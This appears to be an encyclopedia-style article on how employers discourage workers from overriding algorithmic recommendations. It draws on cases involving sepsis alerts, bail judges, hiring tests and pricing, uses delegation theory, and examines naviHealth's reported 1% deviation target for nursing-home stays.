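# Organizational pressure against deviating from algorithmic decisions

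## Overrides, override rates and the cost of disagreeing with an algorithm

Organizational pressure against deviating from algorithmic decisions consists of the burdens that an employer or other institution places, deliberately or not, on people who reject what an algorithm proposes. It arises where software supplies a score, date, route or suggested decision and a person keeps the formal power to decide otherwise. Nurses, judges, welfare caseworkers, insurance reviewers and drivers all work under such arrangements. Targets, forms, quotas, screen layouts or the prospect of discipline can make agreement easier, so disagreement can become rare even if the employer doesn't forbid it.

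Much regulation depends on the person who reviews an algorithm's decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can effectively oversee algorithmic decisions. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, so the presence of a human reviewer can change what the law permits. That reviewer may still be unable to disagree with the algorithm without facing consequences at work.

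A *recommendation* is an algorithm's output that a person is formally free to reject. An *override* is a recorded decision by that person that departs from the recommendation. The *override rate* is the number of recorded overrides divided by the total number of recommendations. *Private disagreement* occurs whenever the person would have decided differently from the algorithm, whether or not they override it. Suppose a nurse receives 100 alerts, would have ignored 20 of them, and overrides 3. The override rate is 3%, and the rate of private disagreement is 20%. The hospital's software can count the 3 overrides, but only the nurse knows about the other 17 disagreements, so two wards with the same override rate may have very different levels of private disagreement.

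### From alert to consequence: a case at UC Davis

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts a case from a Wall Street Journal report involving Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm was not taking the man's leukemia into account. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after an alert, an override needed a physician's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although doing so could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. Beebe disagreed privately but did not override the alert, so an override rate would count her case as agreement.

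An employer can make disagreement harder or riskier at almost every step of such a case. It can set the level of risk that triggers an alert and attach a protocol that turns the warning into an instruction. It can require approval only for overrides. It can assign each nurse so many patients that calling the physician means leaving another patient unattended. Once the outcome is known, it can treat a mistake more severely if the nurse went against the alert than if the nurse followed it.

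UC Davis disputes this. The medical center told the Journal that it recommends the protocols but does not require them, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the action is "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who feels strongly that an alert makes no sense should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. In both accounts, overriding an alert involves calling the physician, which accepting it does not. The accounts differ on whether the nurse needs permission and what happens to her afterwards, and the only evidence on those points is the word of the hospital and of Beebe, who is also a union representative there. The nurse's decision depends on the penalty she expects, so a lenient policy will not change her behavior if she has not heard of it or does not believe it.

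Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* opens with Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who refused to act on a sepsis alert. The alert had flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. The hospital declined to comment on the case and said that AI supports the judgment of its care teams and does not supersede it. The recommendation reached Hart as an order from a colleague, so rejecting it meant defying her. He was also lucky that someone with the authority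 to settle the matter was within earshot.

It is hard to say how common such situations are. National Nurses United, a union with a stake in the answer, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the best interest of patients. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% (about 43) said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The answers are self-reported, and the UC Davis dispute shows that a nurse's account of a rule can differ widely from the employer's.

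### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias*, a person's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is a well-known psychological explanation for low override rates that does not depend on pressure from an employer. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites research from the 1990s in which people followed a system's recommendations even when these conflicted with their training or other information. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among the experienced ones.

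Unlike automation bias, pressure leads people to follow an algorithm they privately disagree with. A radiologist influenced by automation bias comes to believe the machine's mistaken output, so she sees no reason to override it. Beebe disagreed but complied anyway. The European Union document, which treats the two problems under separate headings, notes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Its example is from Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers at the job centers had the authority to change the category, but in some places local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so because the managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

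The two problems therefore need different remedies. Training a nurse to question alerts may reduce automation bias, but it would not have helped Beebe, who was already questioning hers. Automation bias and pressure not to override can also reinforce each other. A nurse trainer in Michigan told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, and clinicians warned that staff who are penalized for overriding the system will come to rely on it more. The clinicians' warning is plausible, but no measurements here support it.

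Algorithm aversion, by contrast, makes people more likely to override an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave this name to people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and they traced the habit to seeing the algorithm err. Their five studies had about 2,400 participants in total. In the basic design, participants used application data to forecast how well real business school students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

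The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. They made 15 to 29% more error than the model on the student task and 90 to 97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, generally even when they had seen it beat the human. Confidence in the model fell after people saw its mistakes, but seeing the human's larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another person's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment does not fully explain it.

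In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found across six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This can be reconciled with the 2015 studies, where participants who had not yet seen the model perform were also more confident in its forecasts than in the human's. Participants distrusted the model after seeing it make errors, and a worker who uses the same system every day sees many errors. Aversion also depends on the choice people are given. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

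So an override does not always reflect good judgment. A nurse who rejects an alert may have information about the patient that the software lacks, or she may be reacting to last week's false alarm. None of these experiments put participants under an employer who punished or rewarded disagreement, so an account of overrides also has to consider the employer's influence.

### A threshold for overriding

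A simple model helps illustrate where organizational pressure enters a worker's decision. It is not an empirical finding or a claim that nurses do this arithmetic at the bedside. A worker thinks the algorithm is wrong with probability p. She incurs a penalty Lo if she overrides the algorithm when it was right, and La if she accepts its decision when it was wrong. Every override also adds a burden c in time and paperwork, whether or not the algorithm was right.

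| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker accepts | 0 | La |
| Worker overrides | Lo + c | c |

Accepting has an expected cost of p × La. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Lo + c. The worker does better by overriding only if the second sum is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

p > (Lo + c) / (Lo + La).

| Lo | La | c | Worker overrides only if p exceeds |
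|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 (never) |

With equal penalties and no paperwork, the worker overrides whenever she thinks the algorithm is more likely wrong than right. If her employer reduces La, the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation, to 2 and keeps the penalty for a wrong override at 10, she needs to be 83% sure. Adding paperwork with a burden of c = 1 stops her from overriding even when she is 90% sure, because her expected loss is 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 if she overrides and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if she accepts. At c = 2 she accepts even when she is certain the algorithm is wrong. Overrides stop altogether once c is as large as La, so a very short form is enough to stop them when the penalty for accepting a bad recommendation is close to zero.

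Automation bias and algorithm aversion mainly change p, by making the algorithm look more or less reliable than it is. Organizational pressure changes the threshold on the right-hand side, not p.

A high threshold does not prove that there is pressure. Lo and La are penalties to the worker, but the same formula can be written with the harm to the patient. If a missed case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as a needless blood test, the threshold that minimizes harm is 50/51, or 0.98, and a hospital would want its nurses to draw blood in nearly every doubtful case. On those figures, a sensible policy would often produce negative tests like Beebe's. The figures don't apply to Hart's patient, because the treatment itself was dangerous. Pressure distorts decisions to the extent that the worker's threshold differs from the one the actual harms would justify.

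McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this gap. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky option, such as jailing or releasing a defendant, and suffers an extra loss if she makes a mistake by going against the algorithm's recommendation. This loss is part of Lo in the notation above. It makes people follow the recommendation too often and make too little use of what they know about the case. They also consider a flat cost on every deviation, equivalent to c, and likewise find that a person may then follow a recommendation she knows with certainty to be wrong. They think this version is less realistic for doctors and judges in general, but apt where the system's designer imposes a cost on deviation regardless of the outcome.

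They also suggest why La tends to be small. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test on an algorithm's advice is unlikely to be sued. When a manager turns down a good applicant whom the software rated poorly, nobody sees how the applicant would have performed. Mistakes made against the software's advice, such as hiring a poorly rated applicant who then does badly, are visible and need explaining. The same pattern can arise without institutional pressure. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that someone who treats the recommendation as a reference point, and feels losses relative to it more keenly than gains, will choose exactly as if an institution were penalizing her for departing from it, so an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell which explanation is correct.

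In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from 2011 to 2013. An algorithm already rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and in June 2011 a state law added a recommendation to release the low and moderate groups without money bail. The method of calculating the ratings stayed the same. Judges could easily override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk," to a court officer on the phone. Albright estimates that the recommendation still raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among cases near the cut-off. This estimate accounts for the law also requiring judges to consider the ratings, which they had apparently disregarded in about a fifth of cases. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, for whom a low rating gave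 the judge no new information.

Albright's explanation is that judges face less serious consequences for a release that ends badly when the legislature recommended it. In the formula, La fell while c stayed close to zero. The data do not directly measure what judges feared, and some judges may simply have deferred to the legislature's known wishes. There is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without supplying new information, but the reason is less certain.

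Different pressures from employers affect different terms in the formula. A deviation target, such as the reported 1% target at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays, raises c because departing from the algorithm counts against the worker even when she is right. Requiring reasons or approval for overrides but not for acceptances raises c by adding writing and waiting. A throughput quota, a required number of cases per hour or day, raises c because an override takes time from the next case. A default on the screen, the outcome that takes effect if the worker does nothing, raises c because any other outcome takes extra steps. A penalty for overrides that turn out badly raises Lo, while a penalty for every override, right or wrong, raises c. Quotas can also have an effect that the formula leaves out, because a worker who has no time to read the file can't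 estimate p.

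## Why managers limit discretion over algorithmic decisions

An employer that discourages overrides may still want good decisions. If workers often think an algorithm is wrong when it is right, their estimates of p are too high, and a higher threshold for overriding will prevent some of their mistakes. The case for restricting discretion depends largely on how often workers make this error.

### The employers' case

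Managers' strongest motive for limiting discretion is accuracy. An algorithm gives the same facts the same weight in every case, while a person may get tired, play favorites or overreact to a vivid detail. If the algorithm is more accurate than the average worker, and workers can't tell which cases it gets wrong, the typical override makes the decision worse.

Employers and courts also want to treat similar cases alike. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who handled similar mixes of defendants. The most lenient judges released over 95% of them and the strictest just over 70%, so a defendant's freedom before trial depended partly on which judge was on shift. If all the judges followed one algorithm, they would remove that variation but repeat the algorithm's errors in every courtroom. *When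 Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) cites a hiring algorithm trained on successful applicants' resumes, most of them from men. Recruiters who always followed it would have consistently treated women worse than men.

Uniform decisions are also easier to defend in court. An employer can produce the criteria it applied to everyone, but it may have to rely on a supervisor's memory to explain an exception.

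Other motives are financial. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined service jobs in which the median worker left after 99 days, although employers paid for training that lasted from a week or two to a couple of months. A hiring rule that finds people who stay longer saves much of that expense. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of a company that let its sales staff adjust prices locally. Optimizing prices centrally for each market could have raised profits by up to 27%, although this figure is a projection, not a trial result.

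Firms can also use algorithms to depend less on experienced staff. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* modeled each salesperson at a company by regressing her past prices on what she knew when she set them, such as the cost of the material, the size of the order and the client's identity. The company could then apply her expertise to every order, which protects it if she leaves and weakens her position if she asks for a raise.

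### Measuring overrides when some outcomes are missing

It is hard to tell whether overrides help because some of the outcomes needed for the comparison are never observed. A firm sees how long its hires stay, but not how long rejected applicants would have stayed. A court can record whether released defendants miss a hearing, but not whether jailed defendants would have missed one. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes, so the reliability of their conclusions depends on the method they use.

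Hoffman, Kahn and Li used data from 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled work, similar to data entry or call center jobs. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced this test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

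The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Exceptions averaged 22% of the maximum possible with the available applicants. The post-test data covered 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires. Recruiters with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test.

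Comparing recruiters instead of individual applicants avoids the problem of missing outcomes. A recruiter who makes exceptions only when she knows something the test doesn't capture should make better hires. Recruiters who made more exceptions had worse hires, so bias or error must have played a part, though not every exception was necessarily a mistake.

For a more direct check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month but who started work later. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow one, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. When recruiters picked a red applicant first, the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and the yellows about 12% longer. The comparison still leaves out applicants who were never hired.

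The data also didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the recruiter then hired a yellow one, that hire counted as an exception even though she hadn't chosen to make one. The result held when the researchers kept only the applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. They found no evidence that exceptions brought in more productive workers, but they had output figures for only about a quarter of hires.

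Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used a better method to estimate the missing outcomes. Their data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge did not look worse just because she preferred to release more people. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

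The judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. Within each shift, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate of the whole group, including the people in jail. They repeated this for different cut-offs on the risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate. The method assumes that the line continues to hold beyond the most lenient judge's release rate. A version that extended the line only as far as that rate, and allowed for the worst and best cases beyond it, still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

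Angelova and colleagues' main estimate was that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct on average than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random, though the margin of error is wide. The version of the paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same headline result.

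A company can run an experiment to measure how overrides affect profit. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products in the growth stage. This may be because the tool has less sales history to learn from when a product is newer, while a merchant may already have noticed that customers want it.

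In these studies, the people making decisions had limited opportunity to gain useful information that the algorithm lacked. The recruiters were filling simple jobs with no teamwork and generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman, Kahn and Li warn that a manager's judgment may be more valuable in skilled work, and cite research by Li and Agha (2015) in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals supplied useful information that résumés and other metrics did not. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the law gave them a single, measurable goal. A bedside nurse, by contrast, can notice things that the software has no data on, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's dialysis catheter.

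Angelova and her co-authors cite medical research that points in both directions. Abaluck and others (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

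### Delegation theory and the permitted band

Economists study this trade-off as a problem of delegation. A *principal*, such as a firm, decides which choices to leave open to an *agent*, such as a manager, who knows more about the case but may want something different. Discretion benefits the principal when the agent's private information improves decisions more than her bias and errors worsen them.

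Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, works this out for hiring. The firm and the manager both see an applicant's test score, but only the manager sees the interview. She cares about the applicant's quality plus a personal bias for or against that applicant. An honest misreading of the interview has the same effect as a bias, so the term can cover noise as well. Suppose the manager values one applicant one unit more than another with the same test score. If quality, bias and the errors in both signals follow normal distributions, the firm should expect the true difference in quality to be

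w = I / (I + B).

Here, I is the variance in the manager's beliefs about quality among applicants with the same score, which measures how much she learns from the interview beyond the test. B is the variance of her bias. The firm should count 80% of the difference she reports if I is 4 and B is 1, but 20% if I is 1 and B is 4.

The weight w is above zero whenever the manager learns anything from the interview. In this model, a ban on discretion is therefore best only when she knows nothing beyond the test score, her bias outweighs everything else, or the test is perfect. Complete freedom can still be worse than a ban, because a strongly biased manager would hire too many low scorers she likes. The best contract lets the manager choose anyone, provided that the average test score of her hires reaches a minimum. If she concludes from an interview that a low scorer is excellent, she can hire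 that person and offset the low score by hiring higher scorers elsewhere. The final version of the paper, which Frankel published in *Econometrica* in 2021, keeps this rule.

The minimum average is related to an older idea, which is to limit the range of a single decision. Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977 for one decision along a scale, such as a price or a length of time. According to Frankel, several later papers, including Alonso and Matouschek (2008), found that under certain assumptions the best rule lets the agent choose freely within an interval. The rule sets a ceiling for an agent who tends to go too high and a floor for one who tends to go too low.

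In a made-up example, a salesperson can tell the best price for each customer, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120. She likes to close sales, so she prefers to charge a few dollars less. The firm's loss is the square of the gap between the price she charges and the best one. The firm can impose a price of $100, give her full discretion or set a price floor.

| Her preferred discount | Average loss, fixed price of $100 | Average loss, full discretion | Best floor | Average loss with that floor |
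|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 133.3 | 25.0 | $85 | 20.8 |
| $10 | 133.3 | 100.0 | $90 | 66.7 |
| $15 | 133.3 | 225.0 | $95 | 112.5 |
| $20 | 133.3 | 400.0 | $100 | 133.3 |

At a $15 discount, full discretion is worse for the firm than a fixed price, but a floor of $95 is better than both. The salesperson still uses her knowledge when a customer would pay a high price, and the floor stops her from going too low with the others. When the discount reaches $20, the floor rises so far that she charges everyone $100. If the firm doesn't know whether a particular salesperson tends to price too high or too low, it can add a ceiling and let her choose prices within a band around the recommendation.

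The band should be wider when the worker has more information that the algorithm lacks, and narrower when the algorithm is more accurate or the worker more biased. By this logic, a very narrow band, such as the reported 1% target at naviHealth, makes sense only if staff know little that the algorithm doesn't or can't be trusted to make good use of what they know.

Frankel also considers a firm that doesn't know how good or biased its managers are and sets the same floor for all of them. Managers may reach the floor because they have found many strong applicants with low scores or because they are biased, so a manager who keeps reaching it may be the firm's best judge of applicants. The model also assumes that managers learn from interviews without effort. In practice, a manager who expects to be overruled in every disagreement has less reason to examine a case closely, so a strict floor could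 reduce the information managers gather.

### From a bad average to fewer overrides

Going by the average bail results, a court would do better to allow judges no discretion than unlimited discretion. But the judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang classed as less skilled raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the more skilled judges lowered it by 1.5 points. A ban on discretion would therefore also eliminate the more skilled judges' improvements.

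Pressure that applies to everyone, such as requiring a long form for each override, has a similar problem. It deters the people who are least sure that the algorithm is wrong, which helps only if the people who are sure are usually right. Employers also can't rely on targeting the people who override most often. Frequent overrides were a bad sign among the recruiters, but skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often.

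The skilled judges are also hard to identify. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rate any one of them reliably, and most employers have less data. Years of experience didn't help to identify the skilled judges. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but prior police work would be a crude and unfair basis for deciding who gets discretion.

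The online fashion retailer Zalando tried sorting overrides of its pricing algorithm instead of the managers who made them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there; three of the four authors worked for the company. The algorithm set the discount on each product in each country, and category managers could propose a deeper one. The managers followed fashion trends closely but had to choose a single discount for all countries. Before the experiments, the researchers used the company's forecasts to predict how each manager's price would affect the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price.

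The researchers began with about 33,000 products whose human prices ranked in the bottom half on this measure, and blocked a random selection of the managers' changes for 15 days. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking the changes raised profit by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because the products were already earning little; one half of them would have lost money.

In the next experiment, which covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, the researchers blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue fell by 38% on the products that managers had tried to change, but the effect on profit was not statistically significant. Blocking the more promising half of these overrides reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to raise it, but that could have been due to chance.

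Selective permission therefore has some experimental support, at least for prices, where a company can check the results within days. But the forecasts used to rate an override come from the same data as the algorithm's price, so an override may be rejected when the manager knows something the data do not yet show. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe pricing software that listed a textbook for $23 million, and another failure in which thousands of products went on sale for a penny, costing small vendors up to £100,000. Rare failures like these may barely affect an average taken over ordinary weeks, but someone has to be free to step in when they happen.

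Overrides in one direction are sometimes useful. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers who were randomly assigned to people whose risk scores fell near the boundary between two levels of supervision. When officers raised the level above the algorithm's recommendation, reoffending consistently fell. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the result does not prove that the officers chose the right people.

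Training and feedback are alternatives to restricting discretion, and the bail study suggests what to teach judges. After less skilled judges heard a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the skilled judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang propose teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set bail, and Hoffman, Kahn and Li propose giving recruiters more feedback on how their hires turn out, but neither team tested its proposal.

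There is less evidence about how pressure itself affects accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so greater compliance under scrutiny did not noticeably improve results, though an election is not the same as a manager's target.

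### Who benefits from fewer overrides

Delegation theory defines bias as any difference between what the worker wants and what the employer wants. By this definition, a recruiter who favors her friends is biased, and so is a nurse who gives more weight to a patient's comfort than her hospital does. The mathematics for limiting their discretion is the same in both cases, and it can't be used to judge whether the employer's goal is a good one.

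In the bail study, the law set the goal and the public stood to benefit. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that if the judges had followed the algorithm while releasing defendants at the same rates, they would have prevented about 300 offenses a year. The court could also have released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, with a lower rate of misconduct among those released than the judges achieved. Restricting these judges would have protected defendants from the judges' mistakes.

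At Zalando, the goal was the company's profit. Managers could only lower prices, so the experiments blocked discounts. In the trial with the weakest overrides, prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but the company earned more. A price that is "accurate" by the firm's standard may just leave the customer with less money. The hiring test has a milder version of this problem, because it favors applicants who are likely to stay in a job that most people leave within months, whether or not staying is good for them.

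An employer's conduct can suggest why it limits overrides. An employer that cares about accuracy has reason to track how overrides turn out and to relax the limits where staff do better than the algorithm. It also has reason to worry as much about errors that save it money as about errors that cost it money. If an insurer makes it hard for staff to approve more care than the software predicts but easy to approve less, accuracy alone doesn't explain the rule, unless the staff's mistakes are mostly to approve too much care.

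## Targets for staying close to the prediction: nH Predict at UnitedHealth

Staff at naviHealth, UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary for care after hospital stays, use the nH Predict program to estimate how long each patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health news site STAT that the company had given staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the program's predictions. This was a deviation target, a performance goal that limits how far a worker's decisions may differ from an algorithm's outputs. UnitedHealth denies using the program, or any such goal, to refuse care, and a lawsuit over this is ongoing.

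The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer saves money when a patient leaves sooner. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive, and for decades many profited greatly by keeping patients as long as possible, so insurers have some reason to question long stays.

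### What nH Predict does and who decides

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The coordinator also answers questions about what the patient can do, such as whether he can read a newspaper and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. nH Predict finds similar patients in a database of about six million and produces a report with an estimated length of stay, a discharge date, the amount of therapy the patient will need, the function he is likely to regain, the help he will need afterwards and his risk of returning to the hospital.

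nH Predict estimated stays to a tenth of a day, such as 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. When Ross and Herman were reporting, naviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions matched what patients needed. The stays in the database also depended on more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A program trained on their stays will predict short stays for similar patients, whether or not the earlier patients had recovered. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful for understanding a patient's condition but objected to how managers used it.

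UnitedHealth described its procedure in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from its managers. About 1,500 care coordinators review the stays of patients already in a facility. Coordinators can approve more days but can't deny them. If they can't determine that the care meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who examines the records and decides. naviHealth has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors, who also handle requests for admission.

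On this account, a coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it. But former coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, said that physicians made the final decision on extra care and turned down most of their requests to extend a stay. The filing describes the procedure in 2026 and the interviews date from 2023, so the rules may have changed. Coordinators may also have had the power to approve all along but rarely felt able to use it.

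### The 1% target

The evidence that the target existed is strong. Ross and Herman found it in internal documents, and naviHealth's spokesperson explained it without disputing it. One document listed a case manager's performance goals for 2023, which included keeping the variance from the predicted length of stay at "<1% overall," down from less than 3% in 2022.

naviHealth applied the limit to the total days for a group of patients, not to each patient separately, so 10 patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for up to 101. The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series, *Denied by AI*, also describes an "overall target." It is less clear whose patients counted toward the total. The 2023 document listed the target among one employee's goals, and a presentation to a larger group of staff tracked case managers' monthly results against it. The case managers met the target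 early in the year but had exceeded it by the summer. The spokesperson said the target was "based on company-wide data," which could mean that naviHealth used this data to choose the 1% figure or that it measured compliance across the whole company. She also said naviHealth did not apply the target to an individual patient's care or use it in isolation to judge an employee.

A 1% limit is tight. If a case manager has 30 patients and nH Predict predicts 17 days for each, the predicted total is 510 days. The limit then allows 5.1 extra days, or about four hours per patient.

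| What happens to the 30 patients | Total days | Difference from prediction | Within 3%? | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leave on the predicted day | 510 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| One stays 10 days longer | 520 | +2.0% | Yes | No |
| Two stay 10 days longer | 530 | +3.9% | No | No |
| One stays 10 days longer, five leave a day early | 515 | +1.0% (just under) | Yes | Yes |
| One stays 10 days longer, one returns to the hospital after 7 days | 510 | 0% | Yes | Yes |

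Under the 2022 limit, the case manager could let one patient stay 10 days longer without consequences. Under the 2023 limit, other patients would have to leave a total of at least five days early to make up for it. If several patients have already left early, she can approve another week for someone else without missing her target, but once she has used up the allowance, every further day puts her further over the limit. Two patients with identical needs could therefore get different treatment depending on how long her other patients have stayed.

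The 2023 calculation included "short stays," in which the patient soon goes back to the hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, adding them would have made the target easier to meet, so the change from 3% to 1% may exaggerate how much the company tightened it. Counting short stays would also mean that a patient's quick return to the hospital improved the case manager's figures.

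Because of chance, it also matters whether naviHealth measured one person's patients or the whole company's. Suppose the 17-day predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. Longer and shorter stays partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total for n independent patients is 8 × √n days. The 1% allowance is 0.17 × n days, which grows faster, so chance is less likely to push a larger group's total outside it.

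| Patients | 1% allowance (days) | Standard deviation of the total (days) | Probability of exceeding the limit by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.1 | 44 | 45% |
| 300 | 51 | 139 | 36% |
| 30,000 | 5,100 | 1,386 | 0.01% |

A large company with accurate predictions could expect to stay within the limit, but a case manager with 30 patients would exceed it almost half the time by chance alone. Exceeding it would therefore be very weak evidence about her judgment. She could reliably stay within it only by influencing when her patients left.

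Stays could closely match the predictions even if the predictions were inaccurate. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, most patients will leave around then because few can afford to stay. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, patients and providers in several states said that insurers often ended coverage on the predicted discharge date, even when the patient needed more treatment.

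The evidence about what happened to staff who missed the target is weaker than the evidence for the target itself. Former employees told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline or dismissal even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one of the three former case managers to give her name, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in the spring of 2023. She gave several reasons for the dismissal, including the length-of-stay target and late paperwork, so the target may not have been decisive. UnitedHealth said it considers "a wide variety of factors" in judging clinicians' performance, and its spokesperson said supervisors looked more closely at the possible reasons when a case manager missed the target. A case manager could reasonably find such a review intimidating, even if nothing came of it.

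Managers also monitored appeals. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, so a single appeal could use up most of the 5.1-day allowance in the example. A case manager could therefore do badly on her target because a patient exercised the legal right to appeal.

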